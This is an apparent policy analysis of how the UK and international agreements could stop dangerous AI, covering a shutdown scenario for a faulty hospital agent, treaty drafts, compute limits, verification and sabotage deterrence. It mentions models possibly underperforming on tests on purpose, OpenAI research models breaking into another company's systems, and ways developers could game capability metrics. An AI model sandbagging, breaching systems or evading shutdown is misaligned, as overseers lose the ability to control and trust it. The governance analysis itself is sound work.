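1. **Detect, 2.00 to 2.45.** Engineers at one company take manual control and ring the National Cyber Security Centre. The other two companies report the same fault. Analysts check whether an intruder has stolen the agent's passwords, because revoking them might then be enough. The logs show that the model itself is choosing the actions.
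2. **Authorise, by 3.30.** Officials give the secretary of state the evidence for each part of the legal test and a list of everyone who would lose service. The building also holds ambulance records, so the minister orders the provider to stop the agent and leave everything else running.
3. **Serve, by 3.40.** The order goes to the provider over the secure line. Its duty manager rings back on a number agreed in advance, because a forged order would be an easy way to disrupt 40 hospitals.
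4. **Carry out, by 4.10.** The provider stops the agent's servers through the control plane and prevents its software from moving the work to a second site in Manchester. It keeps the logs and weights for investigators. The hospitals switch to their fallback.
5. **Confirm, by 5.00.** The provider reports that the agent has stopped. Officials do not rely on its word. They ask the water companies whether commands are still arriving, and the operators of both data centres whether the agent's servers are idle.
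6. **Restore, over several days.** The provider finds and fixes the fault, and AISI tests the new version. The secretary of state reports to Parliament within the week. Ministers let the agent restart at one hospital before the other 39, so that a second failure would do less harm.

The operation takes three hours, and half of that passes before the minister signs. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training job in September, even though it owned the system and did not need a minister's permission. The water companies should therefore be able to disconnect the agent without waiting for an order.

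### The same order, with the model in Virginia

Now suppose the agent runs in an American developer's data centre in Virginia, and the government's power over suppliers is also in force.

1. **Detect.** The water companies' logs show what the agent did, but only the developer can see the model's records. Officials have to ask for them when it is 9 pm in Virginia.
2. **Authorise.** The minister could sign the same shutdown order, but British courts generally assume that an act applies only within the United Kingdom unless Parliament makes clear otherwise. The clause did not expressly cover machines abroad. The minister therefore also signs directions telling the three water companies and 40 hospitals to disconnect the agent.
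3. **Serve.** Officials have to reach 43 British organisations in the middle of the night. They send the developer a request to stop the agent, and the Foreign Office rings Washington.
4. **Carry out.** Each organisation revokes the agent's passwords. If 40 of them manage it in an hour and three cannot find the right engineer, the damage continues at those three. The developer could stop the agent for all 43 at once, and would probably want to, since it is harming its customers. But if American agencies rely on the same model, the US government might ask the developer to cut off only the British accounts.
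5. **Confirm.** British officials can check that the 43 organisations are no longer receiving commands. They need the developer or the American government to tell them whether the model has stopped.
6. **Restore.** Ministers decide when British organisations may reconnect, but the developer decides when to restart the model for everybody else. AISI can test the repaired version only if the developer gives it access.

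Britain can protect itself fairly well in this case because the agent works through accounts that British organisations control. If a model in Virginia had no British customers and was breaking into British hospitals' networks, the hospitals would have no account to close. They could block the addresses it was using and repair the flaws it had found, while it looked for others. To stop the model itself, ministers would have to persuade the developer or the US government to act.

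## Negotiating an international agreement with a shutdown mechanism

With an international shutdown mechanism, ministers would not have to persuade a foreign developer or government to cooperate during an emergency. States would decide in advance which AI work is too dangerous to continue, and each would promise to halt it on its own territory. No states have negotiated such a mechanism, but researchers have drafted several.

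*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the well-developed drafts. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue until a network of safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that states have already agreed on a limit and discusses how they should lift it.

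### What the agreement would limit

Both drafts set their thresholds by the number of operations in a training run. More operations tend to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count the chips that a large run needs.

MIRI's draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and would be monitored. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴, but people could keep using the models they already had.

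| Training operations | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Lowest limit among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed |
| 10²² | MIRI's draft: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft: training becomes illegal |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | EU law: extra duties for developers |
| 10²⁶ | Former US order: developers had to report to the government |
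| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025), estimated |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | Frontier run in late 2026, extrapolated |

The limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. Under it, no country could train even a new model like DeepSeek-R1.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, oversight would start at the threshold, and developers above it would face audits of their models, information security and management. The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit behind the treaty, would ideally apply it to military as well as civilian models. Some of the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed add a level above which only a joint international laboratory could work. One would reserve training above 10²³ operations for the laboratory and cap the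 laboratory itself at 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Better training methods erode any limit of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. If that continued, a run at MIRI's limit *t* years from now would produce as good a model as a run of this size today:

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ operations

After five years that is 2.4 × 10²⁶, about half of what Grok 4 used. After a little more than seven years, a legal run would match the frontier run extrapolated for late 2026. Negotiators could cut the limit by two thirds every year to compensate, but they would eventually have to police ordinary computers.

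MIRI would therefore restrict research as well. States would ban work that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes cheating on the agreement harder to detect, but would allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

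That count of people is becoming a less reliable guide. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, as AISI told Burnham in November. A laboratory that had lost its best researchers might continue with AI agents, which inspectors could not interview. But the agents would need a lot of chips, so inspectors monitoring how chips were used would have some chance of noticing.

### What would trigger a halt

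The ban in MIRI's draft applies from the first day, so it needs no trigger. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, somebody first has to decide that a model has become too dangerous, and the evidence for that will mostly come from tests.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are weak. Changing the wording of a question can change the result, and AISI itself said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so a high score will not convince a sceptical minister. Righetti suggests tests that would, such as a randomised trial in which only some novices have the model's help.

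Such a trial would take time, and developers would presumably keep training while it ran. MIRI's *Summary* of its views on AI governance also raises the possibility that a model might underperform on purpose, so a low score is not completely reassuring. Other researchers would therefore require developers to show that a model was safe before continuing. This makes a halt much easier to justify, but with today's tests it might also make the halt permanent.

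A single agreed number would avoid much of this argument. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

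Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *p*ₙ is the probability of the last token

If a model gave the two tokens of a very short passage probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a floor and developers would need permission to go below it.

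Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to do more of this training, which OpenAI had paused in August over safety. Gaming would also be hard to prevent, because a developer could train its model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other abilities. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on the passages and keep them secret.

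Inspectors with access to the chips can check a count of the operations used in training, but the count is a weaker indicator of what the model can do. Researchers also disagree about whether it should include later training, such as reinforcement learning, or only the first stage. A treaty that counted only the first stage would have the same loophole as one based on perplexity.

Neither number is good enough to justify a halt by itself. They work better as triggers for further checks. A run that crosses a compute threshold could be required to pause at intervals for testing, and the test results and reports of any incidents would go to whoever has the power to halt it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes a similar arrangement. The OpenAI proposal is an agreement among laboratories and gives no outside body the power to stop a laboratory that breaks it.

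### Preparing an off switch before deciding to use it

Governments that disagree about whether to halt AI could still agree to make a halt possible. MIRI calls this building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects and check that everybody has stopped. States would locate the large clusters of chips, pass laws allowing them to interrupt training, and train inspectors, but would decide separately whether to use any of these measures.

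MIRI thinks a disaster short of catastrophe, a "warning shot", might persuade governments to order a short pause, which would give them time to negotiate a longer one. But it cautions that there may be no warning shot.

Support for preparing a way to slow AI extends well beyond MIRI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. They wanted an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026).

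The best argument for starting early is that governments may not act until there is a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only then. If so, ministers will have a few weeks in which they can agree to almost anything, and they will use whatever is ready. Finding the world's chips and training inspectors takes much longer than that.

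MIRI calls the idea uncontroversial because people should be able to halt a technology that might prove catastrophic. It is somewhat more controversial than that, because the same document says humanity would then probably use the switch for a long-term halt, which MIRI considers the only sufficient response. A government that wants only an emergency brake would need the agreement to say so and to set a short time limit on any halt.

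### Who would decide

MIRI would give the main decisions to an executive council that begins with two members, the United States and China. Other states with a lot of power, or particular leverage over AI, might join later. A small council can act quickly, but two members cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If both had to approve a halt, either could block it to protect its own companies. If one were enough, each could shut down the other's industry during a trade dispute. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem because the ban takes effect without a council vote, so a disagreement would leave the limits in place.

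The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give the power to pause development to the safety institutes, whose staff know more about the models than ministers do. The institutes would need far more authority than they have now. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The government's October clause on AI developers might change that for models used in essential services. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill will find it hard to order that company to stop. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, but the treaty also has to include China, and Scholefield and colleagues' 2025 list of institutes contained no Chinese one. China would have to name a body whose judgement the United States accepted.

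Whichever body decides would gain great power over other countries' economies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that monitors training and keeps track of researchers. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest shared control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards.

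This reply will convince people who expect superintelligence soon. A government that doubts it is coming would see two rivals giving themselves a veto over everyone else's AI. That government might be more willing to join if the switch could stop new training but not existing services. MIRI's draft largely works this way, so the council would find it harder to threaten British hospitals than an agency would if every chip needed its permission to run.

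Allowing existing models to keep running now looks like a gap. Scher and colleagues designed the limits in 2025 on the assumption that existing models were safe enough to leave running. They said governments would also need more invasive controls on use if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by operating. In July 2026 OpenAI's research models broke into another company's systems. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but a ban on training would not have stopped models that had already been trained.

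### How states would check on each other

Verification under MIRI's draft has three parts. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, compulsory reporting and tips from employees. Manufacturers would account for every new chip. Inspectors would monitor how owners used their chips, at first through continuous physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as those in Isambard-AI, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.

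The number is so small because it limits how fast a cluster can train a model. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But if methods improved threefold a year for three years, the same chips could train an equally good model in 67 days. The inspections therefore rely on the research ban to keep small clusters harmless.

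The obvious objection is that states would train in secret. How easily they could do so depends on the size of the run. The table assumes 100-day runs at the same 40% utilisation, but on chips like Nvidia's newer Blackwell, which perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for the British supercomputer:

| Secret run | Blackwell-class chips | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|
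| Just reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations | About 120 | 0.3 megawatts |
| Matching the frontier run extrapolated for late 2026 | About 350,000 | 900 megawatts |

A state could hide a small training cluster in an ordinary office building, but the resulting model would be less capable than many that anyone can already download. A cluster large enough to train a new frontier model would need as much power as a large power station produces. It would therefore matter little if inspectors missed many small violations, as long as they caught the few that might produce a new frontier model.

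Scher and colleagues think an agreement should track existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on how many hidden chips a state has, not on their share of the total. Some plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues also doubt that countries would declare all their chips voluntarily, or believe each other if they did. They think large secret facilities probably don't exist yet but could appear as governments come to see AI as a military asset, which is a reason to start counting soon.

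josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains a range of such methods to a general audience, including some that one country can use without the other's help. Those matter a great deal in the early stages. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles by satellite long before either allowed inspectors onto its bases.

### What would happen to violators

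The penalties in MIRI's draft begin with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. Members would also refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the attempt. Scher and colleagues compare these steps to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

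These penalties would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China. A council could not impose sanctions on either of its two founders without breaking up. The UN Security Council could not impose them instead, because both countries have a veto there.

Sabotage, the draft's last resort, is also dangerous. In its own analysis of possible futures, MIRI rejects one in which states restrain each other's AI by threatening sabotage, partly because it could lead to war. The draft reduces the danger by putting inspections and sanctions first, but an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would be just as risky after those steps.

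Finke considers a design in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding a key. But his main analysis assumes that they lack this power and comply mostly to protect their reputations. That assumption is more realistic for an agreement that states might sign in the next few years.

### When the limits would end

A state is more likely to accept limits if it knows how it can get out of them. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed says what would count as success and bring the treaty to an end. Most of them set out only how a dissatisfied member can leave, and several members have done so:

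- Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships.
- The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.
- North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise it.

Finke recommends that the limits last for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A party could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made the agreement unsafe for it.

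The notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke worries most about a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so the members would have roughly that long to respond.

Finke leaves the conditions to the future organisation because every candidate has serious problems. One possible condition is that a model must resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one case, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Another possible condition is a long period without serious AI incidents. However, a state or company that wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period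 under the limits would reveal little about what would happen without them.

The most important choice is what happens when the parties disagree. Under Finke's plan, deadlock eventually ends the limits, so a government that wants to resume training can refuse every proposal. Its companies could stockpile chips in the meantime and start an enormous training run on the day the limits expire. MIRI's draft keeps the limits until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might require years of successful safety research and broad agreement among experts. Deadlock under that draft would prolong the halt, perhaps long after it had stopped being necessary. Great powers rarely give up the right to leave an agreement, so the United States and China would probably insist on something closer to Finke's version.

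### What governments have put forward

Official proposals are much vaguer. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for Burnham's planned Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and "step in".
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

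Only the first guardrail resembles a shutdown mechanism. It relies on somebody being able to intervene, but does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if a company or country refuses. The government promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and these could fill some of the gaps.

Burnham based his warning on the AISI directors' letter of 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. According to the letter, the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster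 than people's ability to control them, and said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. These passages support preparing a way to slow or stop AI, but they don't include a proposal for one.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He did not present a draft agreement, and his term ends in December.

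Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The agreement commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it contains no deadlines or common risk limits.

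| Proposal | Does it contain a shutdown provision? |
|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes: a standing ban on training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Yes: safety institutes could pause development |
| Finke's analysis | It assumes a limit on training and deals with how to lift it |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Partly: laboratories would stop at each limit until they had safeguards, but no outside body could make them |
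| Burnham's guardrails | No: people should be able to step in, but nobody has a power or duty to halt anything |
| AISI's letter | No: the published quotations warn of the risk without proposing a halt |
| Guterres's call | No: it asks for a framework and independent oversight |
| Paris Call | No: it covers testing and alerts, with no common limit that could trigger a halt |

The official proposals could still be of some use in preparing for a later shutdown agreement. MIRI suggests working up to its full draft in stages, starting with transparency and measures that build confidence between states. The Paris Call's alerts and Burnham's second and third guardrails would fit into that first stage. Governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres if they have never shared an incident report.

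### Whether the United States and China would join

A shutdown agreement would achieve little without both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

In September 2026 a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). That position would count against a compact with its own inspectors. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that month that AI development needed to slow down, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

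Other signs are more hopeful. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which also cautions against counting them out, reports that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. An October poll quoted by josefely found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow. In reply to sceptics, MIRI predicts that leaders will act once they understand the danger. It may be right, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet offered to limit its own AI training.

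China and the United States both signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley summit in 2023. It was easy to sign because it committed them to very little. By the summer of 2026 the two were drifting apart on AI policy (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

### What Britain could achieve

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. The role suits a country that has an expert testing institute and whose only frontier developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google. But Krasodomski points out that a broker still needs the United States and China to take part.

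A G20 president sets the agenda and runs the meetings but cannot outvote other members, because the group works by consensus. Its declarations are also not legally binding. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The comparison is not encouraging for anyone hoping to act before a disaster, because Brown was responding to a banking collapse that was already hurting every country in the group, while Burnham is warning about something that may happen.

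According to Enikos, Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. This is a sensible start, because AISI can write a test that American and Chinese laboratories would both recognise, and standards don't require the new oversight body that Washington opposes. If the United States and China refuse even that, Britain could start with a smaller group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. Such a group could share incident reports and practise a joint shutdown, but it could not halt a frontier training run in California.

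Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, but Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait that long to act. Earlier that year, he could ask each government for three modest commitments: to name an official whom others can call at any hour about a dangerous model, to require developers to report very large training runs before they begin, and to ensure it has the legal power to stop such a run on its own soil. Together these would provide a basic shutdown mechanism without requiring a new institution or a decision to halt anything. The third commitment would be awkward for Burnham because his government rejected a general shutdown power in September.

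## Reconciling national capability with international limits

Andy Burnham's support for British AI can conflict with his proposals for international limits on it. Each additional state that can train a frontier model is another government that the others have to monitor, persuade to stop and trust to comply. But a state that cannot train one has little to bargain with, and nothing to fall back on if an international agreement fails.

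Suppose each state that can train a frontier model has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for ten years. If the chances are independent, there is a 90% chance that two such states both keep it, but only a 70% chance that seven all do. The number of pairs that have to watch each other also rises from one to 21. In practice the chances are not independent, because one state's cheating would give the others a reason to cheat too.

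### Whether a British programme would feed a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Loss of control becomes more likely because competitors cut corners on safety. War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can both believe they would win.

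*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) is about the United States and China, and its argument applies only weakly to Britain's plans. The £750 million AI supercomputer would need 14 months to repeat a training run that an American company finished in 2025, so it will not make any laboratory in California or Beijing speed up. The paper also distinguishes a race to superintelligence, which it describes as self-defeating, from the general pursuit of technological advantage, and chips that keep ambulance services running belong to the second category.

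A consortium of middle powers with 350,000 chips would be a real competitor. A national programme can also make an agreement harder to reach, because once a government has spent billions on it, investors, employees and ministers have a reason to oppose any limit that would close it. That opposition could arise at much lower spending, long before the programme produced anything dangerous.

Some people think more competitors, or faster ones, could make the world safer. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating development could make relations between the great powers more stable. An essay from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argues that strong middle powers would protect the world against a failure of the American political system and could press both superpowers to slow down. But its author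 also accepts that more powers could mean more wars and fiercer competition to build dangerous technology. The author lives in Britain and admits to being biased.

### What capability would buy

Supporters of a national programme expect it to give Britain a seat at the negotiations, the expertise to check on other countries, and machines that the government can switch off.

The council seat is the most doubtful of these. Britain would need some leverage over AI to join the United States and China on the council in MIRI's draft agreement. It controls about 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the planned supercomputer would not raise that share enough to sway either country. Refusing to join would not give Britain much leverage either. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country, as long as its members controlled the advanced chips, the factories that make them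 and access to cloud computing. Britain would depend on the members for all three.

Buying a place at the frontier would cost far more than anything ministers have discussed. Reed (2026) reports an estimate by the researcher Anton Leicht that a group of allied democracies could buy one for about $500 billion over four years. If the six G7 countries other than the United States split this equally, Britain would pay £62 billion. Leicht thinks such a plan probably won't happen, because treasuries would be borrowing for a speculative venture with no business case, and the United States could pressure them to stop.

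Expertise is a better route to influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI, a technically capable middle power can mediate between them and certify what they are doing. AISI gives Britain the technical skill, but China might hesitate to accept a certificate from one of America's closest allies. Singapore might find the role easier.

AISI built its reputation by testing other people's models, so this expertise requires computers but not a British frontier model. Inspectors also need to recognise a training run from its logs and power use, and people who have trained a medium-sized model themselves will be better at that.

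Britain's market is another source of influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can still affect how companies deploy their models and what they must demonstrate. This influence is limited because a developer can follow one country's rules in that country alone. A British rule might therefore change the product sold in Britain without changing anything in California.

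Owning the computers adds little to international safety, because ministers can already cut the power to any data centre in Britain, and ownership would not let them stop one abroad. They would gain more control over frontier AI by hosting a foreign company's training cluster. Forethought advises middle powers to build secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to their models, rather than develop frontier AI themselves. But this plan depends on helping the United States to beat China, which would make Britain a less convincing broker between them.

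Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets the more modest aim of having enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to stop dependence from becoming subordination. A tested fallback would meet much of that aim without adding another frontier developer.

### When a state keeps its promise

A government that is tempted to cheat can compare the gain with the risk. Let *p* be the chance that other countries detect the cheating, *L* the loss if they do, and *G* the gain from cheating. The government keeps the agreement when:

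*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a middle power thinks a secret training run that breaks an international limit would be worth £10 billion. It has a 50% chance of being caught, and would then lose £30 billion through sanctions and the withdrawal of foreign AI. The expected loss of £15 billion exceeds the gain, so the government keeps to the limit. These figures are invented, but sovereign compute could change each of them.

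The loss falls, because a country with its own fallback suffers less when others cut it off. If the fallback saves £12 billion, *L* drops to £18 billion and the expected loss to £9 billion, which is less than the gain. The chance of detection rises if the state lets inspectors work beside its machines. The gain can rise, because machines large enough for frontier training make cheating quicker and more rewarding. It can also fall if the country wanted a secret model partly as protection against a cut-off, since a good fallback already provides that protection.

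| What the state has | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compute of its own | 50% | £30bn | £15bn | £10bn | Keeps the agreement |
| A fallback, without inspectors | 50% | £18bn | £9bn | £10bn | Cheats |
| A fallback, with inspectors | 80% | £18bn | £14.4bn | £10bn | Keeps the agreement |
| A fallback that removes £4bn of the gain, without inspectors | 50% | £18bn | £9bn | £6bn | Keeps the agreement |
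| Frontier training machines, without inspectors | 50% | £18bn | £9bn | £16bn | Cheats |
| Frontier training machines, with inspectors | 80% | £18bn | £14.4bn | £16bn | Cheats |

A state with no compute of its own keeps its promise as long as the chance of detection is above 33%, but a state with frontier training machines keeps it only if the chance is above 89%. On these figures, it is much easier for inspectors to make an agreement compatible with a national fallback than with a national frontier programme.

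The model leaves out false accusations, which weaken the incentive to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse honest states with probability *f*, honest states also risk losing *L*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *L* > *G*. In the first row of the table, a false-alarm rate of 20% would reduce the left side from £15 billion to £9 billion, and the state would cheat.

Fear that other countries will cheat matters as much. Suppose the government in the first row thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is training in secret, and that it would lose £40 billion if the rival succeeded alone. If its own secret run would prevent that loss, the expected gain from cheating rises by £8 billion to £18 billion, and the agreement breaks down even if the rival never cheated.

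The model also treats late detection like early detection, although a state that has finished training already has the weights. And it assumes that the gain from cheating is real. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft agreement, Scher (2025) points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy the country that built it along with everybody else. A leader who believed this would see nothing to gain by cheating, but Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

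### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections might threaten each other instead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described a system they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. If one state began a project that might let it dominate the others, or that might escape control, its rivals would sabotage the project. No state would start such a project because it would expect the sabotage.

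In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe escalating attacks that a rival could make, from hacking to corrupting the model and finally to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. They say the system could be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has clearly defined which work would provoke an attack, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the threat also works only if the important people on each side already believe in it. They expect such a system to be temporary,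 because better chips and methods would keep changing what a rival had to watch.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called threats to sabotage rival AI projects "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that such sabotage is a form of self-defence against a state that seeks dominance. It adds that governments need no new consensus to begin, because intelligence agencies already spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them.

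They are probably right about the spying, but preparing an attack is much easier than deciding to carry one out against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think that could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is also when a frightened government would be most likely to make a mistake.

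The proposal gives Britain a reason to avoid owning a single enormous training site. Nobody would risk a crisis to destroy Isambard-AI, but a consortium's 350,000 chips in one place would be worth attacking and easy to find. A fallback spread over ten sites would be much harder to disable.

Other researchers at RAND would centre the policy on this kind of resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a country able to withstand AI-related attacks and shocks gives its rivals less reason to start a conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Britain could contribute to either plan even if it had no capacity for sabotage.

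### British machines under the draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the only proposal detailed enough to apply to particular British computers. Its monitoring rules apply above 16 H100 chips, and Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of what is covered. Isambard-AI is more than 300 times that threshold, and the planned AI supercomputer would be about 2,000 times the threshold on the earlier assumptions about its cost and chips.

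The government would have to declare Isambard-AI within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would monitor the machine continuously. The same rules would apply to the Edinburgh supercomputer, although its main purpose is scientific simulation, and to the ambulance services' two sites, which have 48 chips each.

Both large machines could keep running models that already exist. New training is another matter, because they could pass the draft's thresholds very quickly:

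| Training operations | Rule in the draft | Isambard-AI, using every chip | Planned AI supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Needs approval above this level | 80 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models | 13 hours | 2 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training | 5.4 days | 21 hours |

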